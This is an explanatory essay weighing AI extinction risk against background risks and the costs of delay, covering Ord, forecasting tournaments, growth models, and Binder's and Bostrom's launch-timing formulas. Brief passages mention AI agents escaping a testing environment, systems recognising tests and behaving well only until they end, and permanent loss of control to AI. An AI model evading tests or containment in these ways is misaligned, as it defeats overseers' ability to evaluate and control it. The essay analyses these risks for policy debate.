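The 7% only approximates the risk in a world without advanced AI, because Ord was estimating risks in the world he expected, where AI might help a terrorist design a virus or a laboratory make a vaccine. Removing AI could therefore change the other rows too. The yearly rate is also unlikely to stay flat. If tools for engineering viruses become cheaper every year, 0.07% may be too high for the 2020s and too low for the 2080s.

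Ord asks readers not to take his numbers as precise or completely objective, since they are meant only to give the right order of magnitude. A tenfold difference matters here, because a background risk of 2% would lead to very different decisions about AI than one of 20%. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, worked mainly from public forecasts on Metaculus and gave AI about the same relative importance as Ord did, but gave engineered diseases about a third of the importance that Ord did. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, disputes the claim that this century is exceptionally dangerous and challenges Ord on AI and pandemics, the two largest dangers Ord names.

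Almost four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed four of its risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen, because expected emissions were lower and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to them. He thought the danger from nuclear war had risen because of growing international tension, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for work to prevent one. The changes in pandemic risk were mixed, because COVID-19 exposed weak defences but also led to faster vaccines. He also saw mixed changes in AI, where language models had replaced the game-playing systems that worried people earlier. In the comments on the forum copy, Ord appears to have replied that "mixed" might be a better word for climate too, after a run of unusually hot months.

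### The 2022 forecasting tournament

One person's judgment is weak evidence, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked 169 people to forecast existential risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Eighty participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear policy and climate, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. They worked in teams, argued with one another and competed for prizes.

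Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers also rewarded people on distant questions for predicting what other forecasters would say. They reasoned that someone who understands the other side's arguments is more likely to have weighed them properly. The median forecasts for 2100 are below, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

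| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that in most categories it didn't. Both groups still thought AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, and both thought a catastrophe far more likely than extinction. The second judgment makes sense because people live in so many different environments. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a survey of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone and leave the remaining people unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

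These forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month after the tournament ended, and AI has changed enormously since. In a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored both groups on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. The early results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%. Even if one group had done better, accuracy on three-year questions might not carry over to eighty-year ones.

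### Hoffman's question about total risk

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was a founding investor in OpenAI, thinks it is a mistake to judge the danger from AI by itself. Since humanity already faces pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, he asks whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. According to *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, a written version of one of his video interviews, he accepts that a superintelligent system might escape control but believes that AI greatly improves our chances overall.

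His main example is disease. In an interview with McCarty Carino (2025), *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights*, he says AI is the only thing he can think of that could detect a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, analyse it and produce vaccines quickly enough. If he's right that nothing else could, a government that holds back AI as a precaution makes the next pandemic more dangerous.

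Researchers who worry about AI have made a similar point for years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing AI catastrophes, argues that one reason to work on safe AI is that it might reduce other existential risks, and credits the idea to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky. Hoffman and the risk community therefore disagree mostly about quantities, and his question is a good way to compare those quantities.

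AI cannot remove more risk than the background contains. Suppose the background risk is 7% a century and AI adds 10%, as Ord estimates. Even if AI removed all of the background risk, the total would rise from 7% to 10%. If AI adds only 1%, it lowers the total if it removes more than about a seventh of the background risk. It could do that by cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by a third, since that risk makes up nearly half of the 7%. So Hoffman has to show that the danger from AI is small, as well as that AI has good uses.

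Accepting the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk doesn't make this easy, because their estimate of the other risks is also low. Subtracting their 0.38% for AI from their 1% total leaves about 0.6% for everything else, so AI would have to remove around 60% of the other risk to offset what it adds. On the experts' figures, it would have to remove all of it. These calculations are rough because medians don't subtract exactly. A techno-optimist who dismisses fears about AI as exaggerated also has trouble relying on equally speculative fears about pandemics.

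The calculation must also include the ways AI makes other dangers worse. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum essay, estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to advanced AI, with only half of that coming from systems escaping human control. The rest includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more destructive. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% without the new AI capabilities and 1.5% with them. Hoffman concedes that AI may make biological weapons easier to build. His claim requires AI to improve defence more than attack, but even a vaccine that AI designs in an afternoon may come too late if it takes months to manufacture and distribute.

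Hoffman also told Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, that he compares risks with driving to the airport and doesn't worry much about anything on that level. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, a yearly risk of 0.012%. Ord's estimate of 10% a century for AI is about 0.1% a year, nearly nine times as high, and a car crash doesn't threaten the rest of humanity. By Hoffman's test, Ord's estimate would be a reason for serious protective effort, which Hoffman says he supports for risks of that size.

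His case looks better over longer periods. At 7% a century, the background risk adds up to about 52% over a thousand years. If AI carried a one-off risk of 10% and then permanently removed every other danger, the total would be 10% instead. Building AI would break even after about 145 years. This assumes that nothing else would reduce the background risk, and it compares building advanced AI with never building it. But Metavert Meditations' *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, which argues that existential risk is greater without advanced AI than with it, was written in response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and Ord's background risk over six months is less than 0.04%.

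### Is stagnation more dangerous than growth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same long-run reasoning to technology as a whole. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He developed the model alone in 2020 and later revised it with Trammell. In a version from December 2025, they repeat the objection about the baseline, now with a mathematical model to support it. They object that other economists who weigh growth against existential risk use models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe".

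In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Some levels are dangerous, perhaps because people know how to make nuclear weapons but not how to prevent their use. If *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level and *v*(*A*) the speed of progress there, the total hazard over the whole future is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*.

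Dividing by the speed gives the time humanity spends at each level. Going through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves what that stretch adds to *X*. Humanity also reaches the dangerous levels sooner, which may raise the hazard rate in the short run, but it leaves them sooner too.

*Book Review*, a forum review of the 2020 paper, takes from it that humanity needs continued economic growth to get better at reducing existential risks. An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% now, 0.8% in a more dangerous period and 0.05% after it, and that the dangerous period starts at once and lasts a hundred years at normal speed or fifty years at double speed. The chance of catastrophe is then:

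| Path | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stays where it is | 18% | 86% |
| Normal speed | 55% | 71% |
| Double speed | 35% | 58% |

Someone who cares only about the next century should want technology to stay where it is. The fast path is better over periods longer than 250 years, and over a thousand years staying put is the worst choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in their model it is concern for the short term that can justify slowing technology, whereas people usually associate slowing down with concern for the distant future. Goff (2025), in a plain-language account of the model, adds that acceleration may lower civilisation's life expectancy even while it lowers the long-term risk.

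The case for rushing through a dangerous period depends heavily on whether safety follows it. A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that rushing may be a mistake if the danger peaks high enough. In the example, a peak of 4% a year instead of 0.8% would make the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years about 92% even at double speed, which is worse than staying put. A temporary burst of speed improves the odds of surviving forever only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for *X* to be finite, and a permanent rate of 0.05% a year would make *X* infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that people have "surprisingly little" defended the idea that safety follows a single dangerous period.

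They do argue that safety might follow, because rich people will pay more for it. As people get richer, an extra meal or a larger house matters less to them, and staying alive matters more because their lives are better. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's conclusion that faster growth makes society shift resources to safety sooner. Economists call the resulting rise and fall of risk a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

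*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula for this part of the model, in which the hazard rate is proportional to *C*^ε × *x*^β. Here *C* is consumption and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. Suppose both exponents are 1 and society starts by consuming everything it can. If technology then doubles what it could consume, society can give up half for safety and halve its hazard rate without consuming less than before. If it gives up nothing, the hazard rate doubles.

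In the model, a planner buys that safety for the whole society, weighing consumption against survival, but the real world has no such planner. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats policy on existential risk as a collective decision by all of humanity. Since each company in the AI race bears only a small part of the danger, it will spend less on safety than everyone together would want, however rich it becomes. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with input from Trammell, finds some common objections to the 2020 model weak and others strong, and advises readers not to change their views much because of the model.

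Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this, saying that acceleration typically raises the total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself contributes to the danger. Both exceptions matter for AI. The race between companies is an example of the kind of failure Shulman has in mind. That failure could also become harder to correct, because people will pay more for safety as they grow richer only if they still control the economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an economy run by AI, in which the AI might settle on its values before anyone notices that growth is dangerous, and then give the danger too little weight.

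The other exception concerns transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples include "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact". To cover such cases, they let the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If nothing else changes, doubling the speed then multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0, speed adds no danger of its own and the total halves, as before. When ζ is 1, the total stays the same, because each discovery carries the same risk whenever it comes. When ζ is 2, the total doubles. A value above 1 means it's more dangerous to run several experiments at once than one after another, which seems plausible for AI if safety researchers need to study one system before companies build the next.

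Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. That doesn't make it the fastest possible rate, and their result about acceleration applies when all technologies speed up together. Speeding up AI alone fits that description only if AI soon brings a similar speedup to vaccines, computer security and everything else that protects us. Techno-optimist writers tend to leave out these limits. 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) presents it as "structural logic" that slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to suggest that faster AI may be safer.

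Under their formula, a pause can even lower the total hazard. Suppose humanity stays at the 0.2% level for ten extra years, then makes up the lost time by getting through the 0.8% period ten years faster. The pause adds 0.02 to *X* and the catch-up removes 0.08, so the total hazard falls. Without the catch-up, the pause only adds 0.02. And if ζ is well above 1, hurrying through the dangerous period afterwards could add more hazard than the pause avoided.

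## Weighing the risk of building AI against the risk of waiting

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on how fast the danger of launching it falls and on what else may kill people in the meantime. Binder's 2021 forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* combines both in one formula for humanity as a whole. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing does something similar for the people now alive and mostly arrives at much shorter delays, because a person is far more likely to die in any given year than a species is to die out.

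### How long should humanity wait?

Binder assumes that people can launch a superintelligent system whenever they like. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good. If it isn't, everyone dies. Let *h* be the background hazard rate and *p*(*t*) the transition risk of a launch in year *t*. Humanity has to survive until *t* and then survive the launch, so its chance of success is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

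The derivative of this expression is e^(−*ht*) × (−*p*′ − *h*(1 − *p*)), where *p*′ is the yearly change in *p*, a negative number while safety is improving. Waiting therefore pays as long as

−*p*′/(1 − *p*) > *h*,

and the best moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal.

Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and falls by about 5% of its value each year, so that *p*(*t*) = 0.1 × e^(−0.05*t*). The two sides are then equal when *p* = *h*/(*h* + 0.05). If *h* is 0.1% a year, this balance point is about 2%, which the risk reaches after 33 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of success from 90% to about 95%, even with a 3% chance that something else destroys it first. With Ord's figure of roughly 0.07% a year for everything except AI, the best wait is about 40 years. But if *h* is 1% a year, the balance point is about 17%, and launching immediately is best because the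 risk is already below that.

The pace of safety research matters as much as the danger of waiting. If the launch risk *p* never falls, waiting gains nothing, and any background risk is a reason to launch now. Binder points out that if the background risk *h* always stays above some fixed positive level, which would make extinction certain in the long run, people should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is.

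The rule also compares launching now only with waiting slightly longer. Suppose researchers make no progress for 20 years and then find a method that cuts the transition risk from 10% to 1%. The rule favours launching in each of those years, but if *h* is 0.1%, waiting for the method raises the chance of success from 90% to 97%. People who expect a breakthrough can reasonably wait through years without visible progress, although their expectation may be wrong.

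A government that cares mainly about its own survival will use a higher *h* than humanity should, since it could fall in a war that most people survive. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique might then backfire. In the example above, a government that fears a 1% yearly chance of destruction launches once *p* falls to 17%. Suppose *p* is now 20% and will take three or four years to fall that far, but a treaty in two years would make everyone wait until *p* reaches 2%. If a new technique lowers *p* to 15%, the government launches today, before the treaty takes effect. If no treaty were coming, the technique would help a little, because the government would launch at 15% instead of 17%.

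### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some opponents of AI compare launching a superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery, because refusing the operation, unlike refusing to play roulette, does not make a person safe. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

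This version of the baseline objection has an advantage over Cowen's and Hoffman's because it relies on ageing, which is certain, rather than on wars and pandemics that may never come. But it is no longer about existential risk, since humanity survives as new births replace the 170,000 people who die each day. Those deaths make the baseline dangerous only on the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts in this paper.

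His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With aligned superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

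(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below 97%.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom gives the highest acceptable risk for several cases:

| Life expectancy after launch | Life as good as now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
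|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the lower row, AI adds only 20 years, but the acceptable risk is still more than three times Ord's 10% estimate. These are, however, the highest risks worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch. If people can wait for a safer launch, the limit for launching now is lower.

### How long should people now alive wait?

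Replacing *h* in Binder's formula with a person's yearly chance of dying shows why Bostrom's answer differs from Binder's. Someone with 40 years left on average has a yearly chance of about 1/40, or 2.5%. If the transition risk still falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the balance point is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.05), or one third, compared with 2% for humanity, where *h* was 0.1%. People who care only about living to see a successful launch should therefore want it immediately at any risk below a third.

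Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch. If the initial risk is *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With the numbers just used, immediate launch is best up to a risk of 32%, almost the same as before, because 40 ordinary years count for little beside 1,400. These are some of the delays in Bostrom's table, by initial risk and by how much of the risk safety work removes each year:

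| Removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the original lists 14.3 years, apparently a misprint, since the formula gives about 31.) Long delays are best only when the danger is high and progress is slow but not too slow. Very fast research is soon finished, while most people would die before very slow research helped them.

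The death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays, though. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a world population of eight billion. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifetime, but it spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, while most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. If 0.8% replaces 2.5% in the formula, the balance point falls from a third to about 13%, which justifies more patience than the table does for a delay of a few years. The balance point would rise again during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older.

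Bostrom then relaxes other assumptions, including that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as a year now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. The longer life is therefore worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If safety never improves, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

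The prospect of better lives after the launch has the opposite effect and favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% each year and people discount future benefits at 3% a year. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, it would be wrong to launch immediately at any risk above about 34%, because waiting would raise the chance of surviving the launch by a larger percentage than discounting and the risk of dying first would lower the value of the life after it.

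Another adjustment assumes that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. He therefore makes the value of *x* years proportional to *x* to the power 0.74, an exponent taken from health economics. Doubling a person's remaining life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so they need a 60% chance of success to take the gamble. In the comparison of 1,400 years with 40, this adjustment lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

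The table below shows how these changes affect Bostrom's best delays in four cases. Each column after the first keeps the changes already made.

| Initial risk, share removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount | Life twice as good | Extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
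| 50%, 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

The recommended delays are fairly similar if safety improves by 10% a year, but if it improves by 1%, they range from zero to three decades for the same 50% risk. Nobody has measured whether, or how fast, the danger from superintelligence is falling.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

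The calculations so far assume that safety improves at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects most of the improvement to come in a burst, soon after developers have a system that is ready to launch. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system and use its abilities to help with safety work. In his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for weeks or months, then 25% for about a year, then 5% or 10% for several years, and finally 2%.

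One can use his formula for life expectancy to work out when to stop waiting. While safety improves by 70% a year, waiting raises life expectancy if the risk is above 2%. That threshold rises to 8% when safety improves by 25% a year, 32% at 5% a year, and 54% at 2% a year. Suppose a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety improves at the 70% rate for four months. The risk falls to about 13% in those four months, then to 10% over the following year at the 25% rate. Progress then slows to 5% a year, and the risk is below the 32% threshold, so people who want to maximise their life expectancy should launch after a pause of sixteen months.

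Someone applying Binder's formula to humanity, with *h* at 0.1%, would also pause for those sixteen months. But they would refuse to launch at a 10% risk, and would keep waiting until the risk fell below 5%, even once progress had slowed to 2% a year. Both views support a short pause at the end and disagree about whether to extend it for decades.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards a capable system, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, people should speed up the early period if they could choose, because time spent then improves safety less than time spent later. In one case where the system would normally arrive in five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. He admits that the arrival date is hard to change, since it depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition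 between investors.

This advice assumes that a finished system is harmless until launch, which is doubtful because OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026. If each month of testing carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, sixteen months would carry a risk of about 15%. People would then have a 77% chance of surviving both the pause and the launch, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. The pause is worthwhile only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

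Testing also lets people decide when to launch as they learn, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model of testing, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. A system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time. Ignoring any safety progress before the test, a single pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. Passes would also be less informative if the system could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

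Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Developers may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes that a ban exempts. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, and people will have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom doesn't say how likely these outcomes are, and he accepts that a campaign for a pause could help even if it failed, for example by bringing in money for safety research.

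Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause until it has used up its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is now only a few months, while many of the best pauses in his model last longer. To pause for sixteen months, the leader would probably need its rivals to pause too. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle. That would bring back some of the enforcement problems he hopes to avoid.

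### Growth instead of longer lives

Bostrom's large numbers come from people living longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones starts from economic growth instead. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones has a planner choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The best running time is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

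A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. Let today's consumption be 1, and let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year of life at consumption *c*. After *T* years consumption is e^(0.1*T*), so a planner who cares only about life after the AI is switched off maximises

e^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(e^(0.1*T*)).

The planner should stop when another year of growth raises the value of life by only 1%. The three rows below start with the same values today for a year of life (6) and for a small rise in consumption. They differ only in how quickly further consumption loses its value.

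| Value of a year of life, *u*(*c*) | Best running time | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/*c* | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

In the top row, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, so the planner keeps going for decades. In the middle row, no amount of wealth can raise the value of a year of life above 7. Even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk, because a year is already worth 6, and a six-in-seven chance of 7 is also worth 6.

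Jones also finds that the planner will accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life keep their value while extra consumption matters less as people get richer. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life without making anyone richer, and the added years were as good as the others, the planner would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. So techno-optimists who promise cures have a much stronger case for taking risks than those who promise only abundance, at least for people who are already comfortable.

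### Who consents, and who benefits?

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper on timing never mentions consent, which a surgeon normally needs from a patient. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also doubts that a majority would agree. His guess, a plausible one, is that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

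Consent is harder to arrange for an AI launch than for surgery, because a launch affects everyone at once. If safety work removes a twentieth of the danger each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live another 5 years should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 80%, while the limit for someone with 60 years left is about 24%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier date than the healthy and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier still.

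*Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Western political leaders tend to be old, which may give them an extra incentive to rush. The worldwide majority that Haggstrom wants would be much younger, so by Bostrom's reasoning it should be more patient.

Other readers objected that people want more than long, pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to do well and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider love for children, which is a reason to wait, but that people also love their parents, which is a reason to hurry. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it is worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics. Haggstrom anticipated such a defence and finds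 it evasive, because a policymaker may take the conclusion without the caveat.

Even a small concern for humanity's survival makes the best launch date much later. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, people would maximise their life expectancy by launching after about eight and a half years, at a risk of 32%. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. The best launch date for people now alive is therefore only slightly better for them than a much later and safer one.

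Another objection concerns how the calculation treats different people. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A reader inferred that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second deal monstrous, and the first might well be worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the lottery gives the survivors and the dead very unequal lives. These are good replies, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out and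 that a policymaker using it would have to add.

The average also doesn't show who would receive the treatment. Suppose that after a successful launch one person in ten gets 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. The average is then 176 years, so launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any years.

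The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* lists this among the model's biggest weaknesses, since people can easily imagine a permanent tyranny run by their political enemies. If a failed launch instead left everyone alive for 1,400 years, with lives as bad as those after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

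The last assumption is that superintelligence would extend life so much. A system able to defeat all of humanity could presumably also do extraordinary medical research, so someone who believes the risk argument can't easily dismiss the benefit. However, killing people takes less knowledge than keeping them healthy for centuries. Suppose a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise brings 60. The average is 194 years, and the highest acceptable risk is still 79%. The conclusion holds even if such a large extension is unlikely, but only because a small probability is multiplied by an enormous benefit. Many techno-optimists distrust that kind of reasoning when people use it on behalf of the far future.

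Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. If it raised the average remaining life to 200 years, the risk limit for an immediate launch would fall from about a third to 8%, again with safety improving by a twentieth a year. Bostrom has a similar example, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then do people less harm than waiting ten years does now. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible. It is also a reason to fund research on ageing, which would make waiting less harmful without increasing the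 danger from AI.

### How much delay is a percentage point worth?

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* leaves the distant future out of the calculation for a different reason. It argues that people can't forecast that far ahead, which is why nobody would enter a devastating war for benefits predicted over the next billion years. It then offers two trade-offs to test a view about AI. According to the essay, delaying AI by a year would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but delaying it by a decade to lower the risk by one point would not, because nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die.

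The second figure is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in a decade, and waiting that long would lose that many lives only if AI would have prevented every death. Both verdicts still hold for someone who counts only people now alive. With eight billion people in the world, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. Ten points equal 800 million, far more than the 62 million deaths in a year, while one point equals far fewer than the 620 million deaths in a decade.

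A delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, 0.4 points are enough. With a transition risk of 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about 8% of the danger each year to achieve a 0.8-point reduction. Neither trade-off is close to the break-even point. The difficult cases are delays of a year or two that might lower the risk by one or two points, because nobody can measure the size of the reduction well. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

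The essay argues for acceleration mainly on the grounds that the danger is very low and that delay would do little to lower it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong, and the essay argues that AI will too. If so, *p* in Binder's formula would fall with use and hardly at all with time, so waiting would gain almost nothing. Bostrom agrees that researchers learn most from a real system, but he wants them to do much of that learning before full deployment. For most faults, the choice between these approaches affects only how much harm the fault does before someone fixes it. The choice matters far more for a fault that kills everyone the first time it appears, because nobody would be left to fix it.

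## Which losses are irreversible, and for whom?

The deaths of people while the world waits for safer AI would be irreversible, and so would human extinction if a launch killed everyone. Techno-optimists stress the deaths during a delay, while the risk community stresses extinction. Comparing these losses requires considering what each takes away and whether anyone would be left to restore it.

### Death, collapse and extinction

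The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. In a narrower and more useful sense, a loss is irreversible if nobody can restore what existed before at a cost people could bear and within a time that matters to them. This is partly a matter of degree, since people can regrow some forests at great expense. Permanence alone is also no reason for alarm, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and hardly anyone takes precautions against it.

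Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on whose loss it is. If civilisation collapsed and half of humanity died, the loss would be irreversible for those four billion people. But the survivors might rebuild within a few centuries, which would make the collapse reversible for humanity as a whole. Extinction would be irreversible for humanity too, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

A permanent loss of control to AI leaves people alive but unable to take control back. It is harder to recognise than extinction, because people have overthrown many rulers who looked secure. The risk community expects a loss of control to be permanent, reasoning that a system capable of taking control from humanity could probably also keep it.

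Someone with a person-affecting view can treat extinction as eight billion deaths at once. The absence of all later generations is a further loss only to someone who thinks it matters whether those generations exist.

### What waiting can be worth

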